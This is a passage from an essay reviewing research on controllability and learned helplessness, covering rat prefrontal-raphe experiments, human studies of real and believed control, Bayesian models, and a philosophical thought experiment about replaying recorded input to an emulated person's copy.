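In 2008 the laboratory instead used a drug to excite the prefrontal cortex during shock. Yoked rats given the drug had a much weaker raphe response and later escaped well.

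| Shock | Prefrontal cortex | Later escape in the shuttle box |
|---|---|---|
| Rat can stop it | Undisturbed | Normal |
| Rat can stop it | Silenced | Poor |
| Rat cannot stop it | Undisturbed | Poor |
| Rat cannot stop it | Silenced | Poor |
| Rat cannot stop it | Excited | Normal |

Later escape depends on whether the prefrontal cortex is active during the shock. Control activates it naturally, but a drug can do the same. Ketamine, an anaesthetic that relieves depression within hours, activates the prefrontal neurons that connect to the raphe. A single dose protected rats from the effects of inescapable shock a month later. These results weaken any argument from the rat experiments that control itself is indispensable.

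### How control protects later

In 2006, Amat and colleagues studied immunization in three stages. On the first day, rats received shocks they could stop, received yoked shocks, or stayed in their home cages. A week later they received 100 inescapable shocks in a plastic tube with no wheel. The next day they went into a shuttle box, where they had to run across and back to end each shock.

Rats that had spent the first day in their cages and then received the inescapable shocks later escaped poorly. Rats that had controlled the first shocks escaped about as well as rats that had received no shock. An earlier session of yoked shocks gave no protection, so familiarity with shock does not explain the difference. In rats with earlier experience of control, inescapable shock also made the raphe release only as much serotonin as controllable shock normally does.

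The experimenters then injected drugs into the prefrontal cortex at different stages, usually with about eight rats in each group. Besides muscimol, they used anisomycin, which blocks the production of new proteins. Neurons generally need new proteins to make lasting changes in their connections.

| Drug in the prefrontal cortex | When | Did earlier control still protect? |
|---|---|---|
| Muscimol | Before the controllable shocks | No |
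| Muscimol | Just after the controllable shocks | Yes |
| Muscimol | Before the inescapable shocks a week later | No |
| Muscimol | Before the shuttle box test | Yes |
| Anisomycin | Before the controllable shocks | No |
| Anisomycin | Just after the controllable shocks | Partly |
| Anisomycin | Before the inescapable shocks a week later | Yes |

The muscimol results show that the prefrontal cortex has to be active twice, once while the rat has control and again when it meets shocks it cannot stop. It does not have to be active during the shuttle box test, by which time the raphe has either become oversensitive or not. The results cannot be explained by the rats remembering less when their drug state changed between the two occasions, since rats given muscimol both times were also unprotected. Injections two millimetres further forward or back did not remove the protection, although the experimenters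 tried each site in only four rats.

Anisomycin, by contrast, removed the protection when given around the time of the first session, when a lasting change would have to form, but not a week later, when the rat only had to use that change. It has many side effects, including some that depress neural activity. But if it had worked simply by silencing the prefrontal cortex, it should also have removed the protection when given before the inescapable shocks, as muscimol did.

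Baratta and colleagues describe a clearer result than the 2006 paper reports. They say that anisomycin given after the controllable shocks prevented immunization but left the immediate protection intact. In the 2006 experiments, an injection at that time only weakened immunization, and an injection before the session was needed to abolish it. Those experiments also tested every anisomycin rat after a second round of shocks, so they could not measure the immediate protection, though they did show that anisomycin did not impair wheel-turning. Immediate protection plausibly does not need new proteins, since the pathway to the raphe exists before the rat has learned anything, but the 2006 paper does not demonstrate this.

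Other evidence for a lasting change in the prefrontal cortex does not depend on anisomycin. Neurons there fire more readily after controllable shock. Blocking NMDA receptors, which many kinds of learning need, prevents immunization. *Learned stressor resistance requires extracellular signal-regulated kinase in the prefrontal cortex* (2014) reports that blocking a chain of signals that these receptors set off inside the neurons also prevents it. In the tracer experiment, inescapable shock activated the prefrontal neurons connected to the raphe only in rats that had experienced control a week earlier.

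Amat and colleagues suggest that a memory of control makes the prefrontal cortex inhibit the raphe even when the rat has no control. They compare this to an "illusion of control", though the comparison is loose because nobody knows what a rat believes about its wheel. Still, once a rat has had control, the effects of a bad event depend on more than whether the rat can stop it.

The protection extends to other kinds of bad event. In one experiment, rats that had experienced controllable shock were later attacked and defeated by another rat. The defeat took place on a different floor of the building, with different experimenters, so that nothing in the surroundings would remind the rats of the shocks. A week after having control over shock, these rats did not show the surge of serotonin or the poor escape that defeat otherwise causes.

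This protection can also last a long time. In another experiment, adolescent rats (35 days old) received controllable or yoked shocks. Fifty-six days later, as adults, the rats that had been able to stop the shocks resisted the effects of inescapable shock.

Having control over shocks can even make rats more persistent than rats that were never shocked. In the warm spot test, a few rats compete for one warm place on a cold cage floor. Rats that had controlled shocks a week earlier pushed rivals away more often and kept the spot for longer than both yoked and unshocked rats. Rats that controlled the shocks while their prelimbic cortex, part of the medial prefrontal cortex, was inhibited gained no such advantage. The immunized dogs in 1967 had also pressed their useless panels more than other dogs, which is easier to explain if they had learned something from having control.

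Immunization apparently requires a bad event. Activating a rat's prefrontal cortex during inescapable shock protected the rat from the effects of later inescapable shock, but activating the cortex without shock did not. Baratta and colleagues infer that a person who experiences only pleasant events might not become immune to adversity. This inference about people is speculative, and the rat experiments tested only protection against later adversity, not whether control improves a life without adversity.

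### Why helplessness fades

The first theory could not explain why helplessness often fades within days. The revised theory explains this through the 5-HT1A receptors on serotonin neurons in the raphe. These receptors respond to serotonin that the raphe itself releases and make the neurons fire less, so a rise in serotonin reduces further release.

During a long session of inescapable shock, serotonin stays high for so long that the receptors that normally inhibit the serotonin neurons become less responsive, and the neurons then overreact to small events. Controllable shock does not have this effect, because the prefrontal cortex quiets the neurons before much serotonin builds up. The receptors recover after a few days, and the rat behaves normally again.

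Learning to escape and recovering from helplessness are therefore different processes. A rat can recover without learning anything, once its receptors recover. Having control changes connections in the rat's prefrontal cortex, and these changes can protect it for weeks. The first theory predicted that the damage would last as long as a learned expectation, but the lasting effect in the rat experiments is the protection.

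Receptor recovery may not account for every case. *Encore*, a review of animal models of depression, reports that rats can remain helpless for up to a week and mice for two to three days. Some dogs in the original experiments were still helpless a week later, mostly after a second bad experience. Repeated shocks might desensitize the receptors again or cause some other change, and an animal might also learn from repeated failure. The receptor explanation applies best to a single session of shock.

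### Why turning the wheel is not enough

Rats with a silenced prefrontal cortex had control and used it, but did not benefit from it. This may be because of how they learned to turn the wheel, since animals can learn the same action in two ways.

Goal-directed action depends on the contingency between the action and its outcome. An animal does it less if it stops working or if the animal no longer wants the outcome. Habitual action is a response to a cue and continues even if the outcome changes. Baratta and colleagues compare braking at a red light, which experienced drivers do automatically, with overtaking another car, which requires weighing speeds and distances that differ every time. Overtaking does not require conscious verbal thought, so the same distinction can apply to rats.

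Experimenters can tell goal-directed actions from habits by changing the value of the outcome. After a rat has learned to press a lever for food, they let it eat its fill, so that the food loses its value, and then see whether it still presses. If it presses less, its action was goal-directed. If it presses as much as before, the action was probably a habit. New actions usually start as goal-directed and become habitual with practice, but some are habitual almost from the start. Recent stress makes both rodents and people rely more on habit.

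Goal-directed learning uses the prelimbic cortex, the dorsomedial striatum (a region deeper in the brain) and part of the thalamus that sends signals back to the prelimbic cortex. Habits rely instead on the neighbouring dorsolateral striatum and the sensorimotor cortex. In male rats, controllable shock activated the dorsomedial striatum, but not the dorsolateral striatum, more than yoked shock did.

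In 2014 Maier's laboratory tested whether the protection that control gives depends on the kind of learning. Blocking NMDA receptors in the goal-directed region of the striatum removed the protection, and the raphe responded as if the shocks were inescapable. Blocking them in the habit region had no effect on protection. In both cases the rats still learned to turn the wheel to end the shocks. So two rats can have equal control, measured as the contingency between their actions and the shocks, and use it equally, while only one is protected.

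#### Female rats

The difference between these two kinds of learning became important when researchers began to test female rats. Until recently, nearly all the experiments had used males. Females learned to turn the wheel as well as males did and were as good at ending the shocks, but control did not protect them. They became as fearful as yoked females, avoided other rats as much and escaped as poorly. Control did not quiet their raphe neurons, selectively activate the prefrontal pathway to the raphe, or immunize them.

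McNulty, Fallon and colleagues (2023), in *Elevated prefrontal dopamine interferes with the stress-buffering properties of behavioral control*, investigated why control had not protected female rats. When females turned the wheel, the habit region of the striatum was more active than the goal-directed region, the opposite of the pattern in males. Silencing the habit region pushed the females towards goal-directed learning, and control then protected them.

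The researchers traced the difference to dopamine in the prelimbic cortex. During controllable shock, dopamine rose only briefly in males but stayed high in females throughout the session and afterwards. Too much dopamine there can impair the prefrontal cortex and strengthen habits. When they blocked one type of dopamine receptor in the prelimbic cortex, the females' learning shifted to the goal-directed system and control protected them.

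These experiments suggest that female rats can benefit from control but often do not in the wheel task, and the task itself may be partly responsible. In experiments with food, animals tend to form habits when rewards depend mainly on how much time has passed, and to stay goal-directed when each additional response brings more reward. On one time-based schedule with sugar as the reward, females formed habits sooner than males. Baratta and colleagues regard the wheel task as closer to the time-based kind, and propose testing whether females' escape would become goal-directed in a task that links effort and relief more closely.

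Reviews do not always mention this limit. *Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience* (2024) specifies that the prefrontal findings come from male rodents. Another review, *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD*, describes a mouse experiment in which the same proportion of males and females became helpless, but that experiment measured how often uncontrollable shock causes helplessness, not whether control prevents it. Nobody has established whether men and women differ in the way male and female rats do.

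### What control does not change

Even in male rats, control prevents only some of the effects of shock.

| Control prevents or reduces | Control makes no difference |
|---|---|
| Failure to escape in the shuttle box | Reduced preference for sugar water |
| Exaggerated learned fear | Reduced daily running in a wheel |
| Avoidance of other rats | Increased fear of a predator's smell |
| Surge of serotonin from the raphe | Release of stress hormones |
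| Oversensitive raphe neurons | Changes in heart rate and other automatic functions |
| | Many immune responses |

Baratta and colleagues explain the division in terms of brain circuits. On their account, control should change only behaviours that depend on the regions the prefrontal cortex restrains. For example, the infralimbic cortex, another part of the medial prefrontal cortex, inhibits the amygdala's role in learned fear. Rats that have experienced controllable shock are later less afraid of a place where they are shocked than rats with no earlier shock. They also lose that fear sooner and do not regain it later. Silencing the infralimbic cortex removes this benefit.

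Earlier controllable shock reduced rats' learned fear but increased their innate fear. Baratta and colleagues (2007) exposed rats to the smell of a ferret, which frightens rats that have never met one. Controllable shock increased this fear as much as inescapable shock did.

The sugar water result may matter most for welfare. Healthy rats prefer sweetened water to plain water, and researchers use the loss of this preference as a measure of anhedonia, a reduced capacity for pleasure that is a core symptom of depression. Shock reduces the preference equally whether or not the rat can stop it. A rat that could stop every shock may therefore escape well the next day and still enjoy things less. The measure is indirect, since a rat might drink less sugar water for reasons unrelated to pleasure, but the result counts against the idea that control makes shock harmless.

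Stress hormones are also a poor guide to whether an animal had control. Researchers often use them to judge how stressful an event was, but controllable and inescapable shock raise them by the same amount and for the same length of time. Baratta and colleagues conclude that control does not simply make shock less unpleasant.

Experiments from 2026 complicate the hormone result. *Coping with stress produces differential systemic and brain corticosterone patterns* reports that in female rats, coping goes with different patterns of corticosterone, the rat's main stress hormone, in the body and in the brain. If the levels can differ, a blood sample may miss an effect of control on the hormone in the brain. Control still failed to protect the behaviour of female rats in the wheel task.

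Control also reduced ulcers and weight loss in Weiss's rats, so the division between what control changes and what it doesn't is not simply one between brain and body. The raphe and prefrontal cortex mainly explain the passivity and learned fear, and no single circuit explains every benefit of control.

### Is helplessness learned after all?

The claim that passivity is not learned goes further than the claim that control protects. *Is Learned Helplessness Learned (2021)*, a commentary in the *Journal of Psychological Science*, welcomes the use of neuroscience to test a psychological theory but argues that the evidence does not rule out learning in the yoked animals.

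One of its objections is that researchers have not shown that the prefrontal cortex receives equal input during controllable and inescapable shock. Controllable shock activates the prefrontal neurons connected to the raphe, but if the cortex receives less input during inescapable shock, some other region may have learned that action is useless and reduced the input. The circuit findings would then show where the brain uses information about control, but not what the yoked rat had learned. Experiments with the thalamus only partly answer this objection. Activating its connection to the prefrontal cortex activates the neurons that restrain the raphe, so goal-directed learning could reach them by that route, but these experiments did not measure what travels along it in a yoked rat.

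Some evidence does point to a brain signal for lack of control. *Basomedial amygdala activity in mice reflects specific and general aversion uncontrollability* reports such activity in part of the amygdala, and cites an experiment in which inescapable shock activated the amygdala, hypothalamus and locus coeruleus in rats more than escapable shock did. The rat result does not fit easily with the finding that the inputs exciting the raphe are equal in both conditions, since the locus coeruleus is one of them. The amygdala might be more active after inescapable shock because it registers that actions do not work, or merely because it lacks the restraint that the prefrontal cortex applies when they do. To tell which is right, an experiment would have to change the amygdala's activity in yoked rats and leave the prefrontal cortex alone.

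The commentary's other main objection is that laboratory rats have probably never had much control over anything, so a yoked rat does not lose an expectation of control. On this view, people become helpless when they lose such an expectation, as when a student who used to pass exams fails one after another. The commentary proposes giving animals a long period of controllable stress followed by a long period of inescapable stress, with yoked and unshocked groups for comparison.

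Experiments on immunization already come close to this design. In the 2006 experiments, rats that had control and then lost it a week later were protected from helplessness. If losing an expected control were what made animals helpless, these rats should have suffered most. Early results with cage-raised dogs also suggest that little experience of control leaves an animal more vulnerable. But the rats in 2006 lost control for only one session of 100 shocks. Their earlier learning might have broken down if the inescapable shocks had continued for days or weeks, which the proposed experiment could test.

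Individual differences pose another problem for the claim that passivity is the default. *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD* reports a mouse experiment in which only 22% of the animals became helpless. About a third of the dogs in the 1960s experiments also escaped normally after inescapable shock. Supporters of the revised theory can reply that passivity may appear only after a certain amount of shock, and that the amount differs between animals. But then "prolonged" needs a definition that doesn't depend on the result. Otherwise, supporters could explain any animal that stays active by saying that its shocks did not last long enough.

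The evidence from people is the hardest to explain as an unlearned response. If the noise itself had caused the passivity in Hiroto and Seligman's experiments, it should also have affected the students who merely listened. The noise may have been too mild to excite the raphe as shock does in rats, in which case the students' difficulties and the rats' passivity might have different causes. Blame also influenced students' later performance, which is hard to explain without some learning or belief about failure. Human helplessness may therefore involve an unlearned reaction to prolonged distress, a learned expectation that effort will fail, or both.

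More recent reviews have not settled the dispute. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso accept that both kinds of shock initially activate the raphe and that perceived control is associated with more prefrontal activity, but they still describe helplessness as learned. They add that perceived control is also associated with more activity in the neighbouring medial raphe nucleus, another source of serotonin, so a full account may need to include more than one serotonin system. They hypothesise that people could learn to recognise control through training, as a treatment for depression.

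The evidence favours the revised theory for rats after a single session of shock, because researchers can produce the deficits without shock and can remove the benefit of control while the rat still has control. However, most of the experiments on the prefrontal pathway come from Maier's laboratory, and they study only shock. The laboratory uses shock because experimenters can start and stop it on command, whereas it is difficult to give one animal control over a fight or confinement while its yoked partner experiences the same thing. A virtual environment could in principle make such comparisons easier, because software can replay to one animal the events that another animal's actions produced.

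## Real control, believed control and faked control

By the contingency definition, a dog that lies in the shuttle box and takes the shock has control, because jumping would end the shock. An animal can therefore have control without believing that it does, or believe that it has control when it does not.

| | Subject believes it has control | Subject does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Some action changes the outcome | A rat turning a working wheel | A helpless dog in the shuttle box |
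| No action changes the outcome | A person who trusts a dead button | A yoked dog that has stopped pressing its panel |

An operator can put an emulation in any of these positions, and the lower left one is faked control. The entries for animals assume that a dog or a rat can have something like a belief about control, which researchers can only guess from its behaviour. People can say what they believe, and experimenters can mislead them, so most of the evidence that separates believed control from real control comes from people.

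### Changing the belief and leaving the event alone

In 1970 James Geer, Gerald Davison and Robert Gatchel gave 40 male students ten painful six-second shocks and asked them to press a switch as soon as each one began. They then told half the students that pressing quickly enough would cut the next shocks to three seconds, and told the other half only that the next shocks would be shorter. Everybody received ten three-second shocks, however fast they pressed. The students who believed their presses had shortened the shocks showed fewer spontaneous skin conductance responses, brief changes in sweating that indicate arousal.

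The shocks and the switch were the same for both groups, so the instructions must have made the difference. Students trying to beat a time limit had something to attend to besides the pain, and they also appeared to succeed on every trial. Either or both may have had an effect.

David Glass and Jerome Singer, who studied the effects of city noise, had participants work through tasks during unpredictable bursts of very loud noise. They told some participants that a button would stop the noise, but that they would prefer nobody used it. Hardly anyone pressed it. In quiet afterwards, the people with the button persisted longer at insoluble puzzles and proofread more accurately than people who had heard the same noise without a button.

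A working button that nobody presses gives the same experience as a disconnected one. The benefit must therefore have come from believing that the noise could stop, and the experiment could not have detected any further benefit of the button being real. The experimenters' request also gave participants a small social reason not to press it. *The impact of agency on time and risk preferences*, published in 2020, describes a study with an explicit penalty, in which 115 students solved anagrams while a 90-decibel tone sounded in their headphones. The experimenters told one group that taking the headphones off would disqualify them from the study and from a possible $20 bonus. These students technically still had control over the noise, because they could take the headphones off. Showing that an action controls an outcome does not show what penalty the action carries, and a prohibitive penalty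 can leave someone with control in little more than name.

Collins, Baum and Singer, in *Aftereffects Associated with One or Two Stressors*, tested control that people really had and repeatedly used. Participants did mental arithmetic during 95-decibel noise, some with a strobe light flashing as well. Some knew a sequence of keys that stopped the noise or light. Others only heard, falsely, that such a sequence existed. Those with control later found 60% of the errors in a proofreading passage and worked on a letter puzzle for 165 seconds, compared with 49% and 85 seconds for those without. Among people exposed to both noise and light, those who could stop only the noise persisted for 120 seconds, compared with 67 for those who could stop neither, and did not differ significantly on any measure from those who could stop both.

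Collins and colleagues concluded that real and perceived control have comparable effects. The comparison is flawed because people who can cut a noise short presumably hear less of it. Participants who had control also knew they had it, so the benefit of having control can't be separated from the benefit of believing in it.

### When people disagree about the same button

In *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions* (2025), Meier, Meine and colleagues measured belief and control in the same people. They had 130 healthy young adults do a task while receiving shocks to the hand together with bursts of noise, and 38 others do it without either. On each of 45 trials, a shape appeared and participants had to find out by trial and error which arrow key went with it. They told all 130 that the correct key would stop the shocks and noise, but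 this was true for only 50 of them. For the other 80, trial lengths matched averages from the group with control.

The experimenters tried to keep yoked participants from believing they had control. People with control got faster and the experimenters shortened their trials as the session went on, so the yoked participants' trials would have got shorter too, and they might have credited their own key presses. The experimenters therefore made the shape appear earlier for yoked participants, and the shocks continued for a while after each press. Even so, about half of the people without control reported some control. The experimenters had first told half of the 80 participants, also falsely, that they coped better than 91% of other people, which may have encouraged the belief.

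People's perceived control predicted how bad they felt afterwards, even after accounting for whether they really had control. The effect may partly run the other way, since someone whose mood is sinking may rate their control lower. Meier and colleagues registered the study in 2025, more than five years after collecting the data, so the registration is not evidence that they chose their analysis in advance.

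People can feel less helpless without feeling less pain. In an earlier version of the task, described in *A Translational Paradigm to Study the Effects of Uncontrollable Stress in Humans* (2020), people with control felt they had more of it than people without, as expected, but both groups rated the shocks and noise as equally unpleasant. This agrees with the rat evidence that control changes the after-effects of shock more than the shock itself. The findings on stress hormones are harder to reconcile with the rat evidence. In *Controllable and uncontrollable stress in humans*, ten volunteers heard 100-decibel noise that they could control on one day and not on another. Without control they felt more helpless, tense and depressed, and had more of the pituitary hormone that drives the adrenal glands. In male rats, however, controllable and inescapable shock raise stress hormones equally. The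 human study was too small to show why the results differ.

Buetti and Lleras (2012), in *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events Can Alter How We Experience*, review mixed findings on perceived control. A feeling of control fairly reliably calms people while they wait for something unpleasant, and it makes them willing to tolerate more of it. During the event itself, some experimenters found less bodily arousal and others found more.

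In their own experiments, Buetti and Lleras created an illusion of control without false instructions. When people press either of two keys to get a happy face, they say they have some control if the face appears 75% of the time, and little or none if it appears 25% of the time, even though their choice of key makes no difference in either case. Buetti and Lleras had people choose between keys to try to avoid unpleasant pictures, and then judge how long each picture lasted. When people who feared spiders felt little control, they judged unpleasant pictures to last longer than pleasant ones. This distortion vanished when they felt they had a lot of control, but appeared in another group that saw the same pictures without that feeling. In a final experiment, with people who did not fear spiders, a strong sense of control did not remove the distortion for the most arousing pictures.

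According to *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control*, people outside the laboratory almost never know the true contingency between actions and outcomes, so they cannot tell for certain that someone's sense of control is mistaken. An emulation's operator can tell, because the operator can read the code that produces every outcome in the virtual world.

### Control in the human brain

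In rats, control protects through the medial prefrontal cortex. Three brain-imaging experiments tested for a similar mechanism in people. They differ in whether the control was real and in whether researchers scanned people as they waited for the unpleasant event or as they experienced it.

Kerr, McLaren and colleagues (2012), in *Controllability Modulates the Anticipatory Response in the Human Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, scanned 21 people with a phobia of snakes. A coloured cue showed whether a fast button press could cancel a coming snake video or whether chance would decide. While people waited, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, was more active when they could cancel the video. They also pressed faster on those trials, averaging 459 milliseconds against 482. In the 12 participants whose scans fully covered the ventromedial prefrontal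 cortex, its activity was linked to activity in the amygdala, as the rat account would suggest, though 12 people are very few for this kind of analysis.

Participants in this experiment could affect the outcome of each trial by being fast, but they had almost no control over how many snakes they watched in total. To make people succeed about half the time, the software gave them less time after each success and more after each failure. A participant who got faster over the session would therefore still have watched roughly as many snakes.

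Wade‐Bohleber, Haugg and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex*, faked control by telling 25 healthy adults that on some trials a button press could influence the length of a sound. The sounds ranged from bubbling water to scraping metal, and the press never affected their length. People also pressed the button on the trials without supposed control, so the two conditions differed only in what they expected. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was again more active when they expected control, as were regions that respond to the prospect of reward, including the ventral striatum. Wade‐Bohleber and colleagues had predicted the reward result because they thought anticipating control was itself rewarding.

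Neither experiment shows how control affects the response to the unpleasant event, which Limbachia, Morrow and colleagues (2021) studied with yoked pairs in *Controllability over stressor decreases responses in key threat-related brain areas*. When two circles on a screen touched, both members of a pair got a mild shock and a loud buzz. One could end them by pressing a button repeatedly to turn a virtual wheel, while the other's presses did nothing and their shocks lasted just as long. People with control had weaker responses in the front of the insula and in the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a small region that responds to drawn-out and uncertain threat. The researchers put the probability of a real difference at about 99% in each region. Participants sweated equally with or without control, though.

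| | Was the control real? | What the scan captured | Medial prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kerr and colleagues | Yes, on each trial | Waiting for a snake video | More active with control |
| Wade‐Bohleber and colleagues | No | Waiting for a sound | More active with expected control |
| Limbachia and colleagues | Yes | The shock and buzz | No clear difference in the main analysis |

Expecting control therefore activates the human prefrontal cortex whether or not the control exists. The evidence is weak that this region does the same thing in people as in rats during the shock itself. Limbachia and colleagues found more activity in a nearby frontal area during controllable shocks only after they relaxed their statistical threshold, and other experimenters have found less ventromedial activity when threats were controllable.

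### Working out whether an action matters

A subject has to infer a contingency from what happens when it acts, and its conclusion depends partly on what it expected beforehand. Quentin Huys and Peter Dayan described this idea mathematically in *A Bayesian formulation of behavioral control* (2009). They treat helplessness as a belief about how much control new environments are likely to offer, and show that a belief that looks maladaptive can come from sound reasoning about misleading experience.

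Suppose that a subject is trying to stop a noise and considers only two possibilities. If it has control, each attempt succeeds 80% of the time. If it has none, the noise stops in time for half of its attempts anyway. Each success is then 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 times as likely under control as without it, and each failure is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 times as likely. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by these factors:

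odds of control afterwards = odds beforehand × 1.6^successes × 0.4^failures

Five successes in 10 attempts multiply the odds that a subject has control by 1.6⁵ × 0.4⁵, or about 0.107. A subject that was 50% sure it had control started at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 0.107 to 1, a belief of about 10%. A subject that was 95% sure started at 19 to 1 and ends at about 2 to 1, a belief of 67%. Both saw the same events and reasoned correctly, but the first has more or less given up while the second still has good reason to try.

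| Belief beforehand | After 5 successes in 10 | After 10 in 20 | After 15 in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 67% | 18% | 2% |

This is one reading of immunization, in which an animal that has already controlled shocks strongly expects action to work when it meets inescapable ones, and one bad session does not destroy that expectation. The same arithmetic explains why a discouraged subject is slow to notice that things have improved. If the subject whose belief fell to 10% gets real control and succeeds 8 times in 10, its belief climbs only to 42%, whereas a subject starting at 50% would reach 87%.

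Students show a similar sluggishness in experiments. Maier and Seligman describe another anagram experiment in which students who had heard no noise spotted the shared letter order after about four correct answers in a row, while students who had heard inescapable noise needed about seven. In another task, students sorted cards against the clock while the experimenter secretly decided whether they succeeded. Those who had heard inescapable noise barely changed their estimate of their chances after each success or failure. They would have had no reason to change it if they thought the results didn't depend on their skill.

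A subject can also develop an illusion of control by reasoning correctly from a wrong baseline. Suppose the desired outcome follows 15 of 20 key presses, and would have followed 15 of 20 moments without a press. If the subject assumes the outcome would occur 50% of the time if it had no control, and never tests this by leaving the key alone, its belief that it has control will rise from 50% to 92%.

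However, the simple model explains immunization in rats poorly. In the table, a 95% belief falls to 2% within 30 attempts, but the rats in the 2006 study were still protected after 100 inescapable shocks. For the model to fit, the rats would need to have started with an extraordinarily strong belief or made very few attempts in a tube with no wheel.

*Learned helplessness and generalization* (2013) gives a better answer. In it, Falk Lieder, Noah Goodman and Huys model a subject that learns at three levels of abstraction at once, from what a particular action does to how much actions matter in general. Such a subject can decide that nothing works in the tube and still think that actions usually work, much as people do when they blame a broken button and not themselves. Lieder and colleagues showed that this kind of learning is enough to reproduce the main deficits after inescapable shock,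 including poorer learning about rewards. But the model describes what a subject ought to conclude, and only evidence can change the subject's beliefs, so it cannot explain why a drug that excites the raphe makes rats helpless when they have experienced nothing uncontrollable.

In *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability* (2022), Romain Ligneul and colleagues proposed that the brain estimates control by comparing the predictions of two models. An "actor" model predicts what will happen next from the current situation and the person's own action, and a "spectator" model predicts it from the situation alone. If the actor model predicts better, the person's actions must be affecting what happens. Activity in the striatum and medial prefrontal cortex tracked the difference between the two models' errors, and people who had been through inescapable stress relied more on the spectator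 model.

A low estimate of control may also change how a subject chooses. Working out the value of each action takes effort, which is wasted if actions do nothing. It is easier to fall back on Pavlovian responses, approaching signs of reward and holding still at signs of loss. Holding still under threat looks a lot like helplessness. Csifcsák, Bjørkøy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation above the Medial Prefrontal Cortex Facilitates Decision-Making*, with 103 adults playing a card game. Some players learned which cards to pick up and which to leave, while others unknowingly received the wins and losses of a paired player. Weak electrical stimulation over the medial prefrontal cortex reduced the Pavlovian tendency in players without control and helped them do better once control returned.

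Those players did have a little control, because they always lost one point for picking up a card. The experimenters kept that rule to discourage active play. They also had to abandon a planned exclusion rule that would have removed 50 of the participants, although they did so before analysing the data.

### A recording played to an exact copy

In every experiment so far, a subject without control could in principle have found out that it had none by acting differently and watching whether anything changed. An emulated subject could be put in a situation where this test would not reveal its lack of control.

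1. An emulated person spends an hour in a virtual room. At minute 20 a noise starts, she presses a button, and the noise stops. The operator has saved the exact state of her brain at the beginning of the hour and records every signal that reaches it during the hour.
2. The operator starts a copy from the saved state and runs it in an open loop on the recorded signals.

If the software is deterministic, the copy must go through the hour exactly as the original did, because it starts in the same state and gets the same input at every step. At minute 20 it decides to press the button, sends the command, sees its virtual hand move because the recording contains that sight, and hears the noise stop. It notices nothing odd, because noticing would require its brain state to differ from the original's.

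Yet the copy has no control over the noise. The noise would have continued if the original had not pressed the button, but for the copy it would have stopped either way, because the recording was already fixed. The contingency is therefore 1 − 0 = 1 for the original and 1 − 1 = 0 for the copy. Both are deterministic, so perhaps neither could have done otherwise, but contingency does not require that. It compares what would follow from each action if it occurred, which the operator can test by restarting each of them at minute 20 and blocking the command to press. The illusion would then break for the blocked copy, because it would see its hand press a button it had not pressed.

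The arrangement is an extreme case of the triadic design. An ordinary yoked subject can learn that events don't match its actions, but the copy is yoked to someone who does exactly what it does, so events always match. If it estimates control by comparing actor and spectator models, its actor model will predict the noise correctly, and it will justifiably conclude that the button works. Its emulated prefrontal cortex will behave as the original's did, so the copy will also have any protection that the original gained from its hour of control. Similarly, drugs that excite the prefrontal cortex protect rats from shocks they cannot stop.

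The case is fragile because the copy's state will drift if it draws different random numbers, or if its processors add long sums in a different order and round them differently. Sooner or later it will turn its head left while the recording shows the room from the right. A person with a biological brain could never be in this position, because nobody can restore a living brain to an earlier state.

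### What the copy is missing

Experience-based views of welfare hold that how well someone's life goes depends only on what it is like for them. On these views, the copy's hour is exactly as good or bad as the original's, provided that both have experiences and the experiences are the same. Real control matters only through its effects on experience, and in this hour the recording has the same effects.

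Much has been written about that proviso. *Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin, 1989) describes a machine with almost no working parts that goes through a fixed sequence of states for one particular input. Alone, it does not compute anything, because it would not respond properly to any other input. Maudlin then imagined adding machinery that would take over if the input were different. The system would then carry out the computation, although the added parts never move on the actual input. If consciousness depends on computation, adding these idle parts would make the system conscious. Maudlin thought this was hard to accept for anyone who also thinks that experience depends on what a system is physically doing.

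The operator replays only the input to the copy in the virtual room. The copy's brain model still computes every neuron's next state and would respond differently to a different signal, so anyone who accepts that the original has experiences because of its computation should accept that the copy has them too. The case is harder if the operator also plays back the recorded activity of the neurons, so that no neuron's state depends on any other's. The display may look the same, but nothing in it computes a decision to press a button. People who think that consciousness requires a working causal structure will say that this playback feels nothing, while those who think that the sequence of activity is enough will have to say that it feels something.

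Nick Bostrom's *Quantity of experience* (2006) argues that two brains in identical states have two experiences, not one shared between them. Replaying a painful hour would then cause a second hour of pain, in a subject that could do nothing about it and could not know that. On the opposing view, identical brain states produce only one experience, so the replay would add neither harm nor benefit. Bostrom also argues that computers with unreliable or partly duplicated components could produce a fractional amount of experience. This would make it uncertain how much weight some replays deserve, even if everyone agreed that identical brains have separate experiences.

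Autonomy-based views reach a different conclusion about the same hour, because they hold that shaping your own life by your own choices is good apart from how it feels. Robert Nozick's experience machine, from 1974, is the best-known argument for caring about more than experience. The machine would give its user any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Nozick thought many people would refuse, partly because they want to do things and not just feel as if they were doing them. The copy decides to stop the noise and thinks it is doing so, but its decision does not stop the noise.

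The copy plays no causal part in stopping the noise in its room, because the noise stops according to a recording. A defender of the copy could still compare it to a man in an example from Harry Frankfurt (1969). The man decides for his own reasons to do something, while someone else stands by, ready to force him if he decides otherwise. He could not have avoided the act, yet Frankfurt judged him responsible because the other person never had to intervene. The copy also acts for its own reasons and could not have changed the outcome, but unlike the man's decision, its decision does not bring the outcome about.

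Whether the copy had such a part depends a little on who it is. In the recording, the noise stops at minute 20 because the original pressed the button. If the original and the copy are one person, then her choice did stop the noise, an hour earlier, and she is now living through the result a second time. If they are two people, just as Bostrom's argument suggests they have two sets of experiences, the copy is living with the results of someone else's decisions. There is little wrong with the copy's hour if autonomy is mainly a matter of acting for one's own reasons, but if autonomy requires choices to have effects, the hour contains no successful choice. The two accounts differ even more for a mouse, which wants the noise to stop but may have no wish to be the one who stops it.

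## Control, choice and predictability in captivity and care

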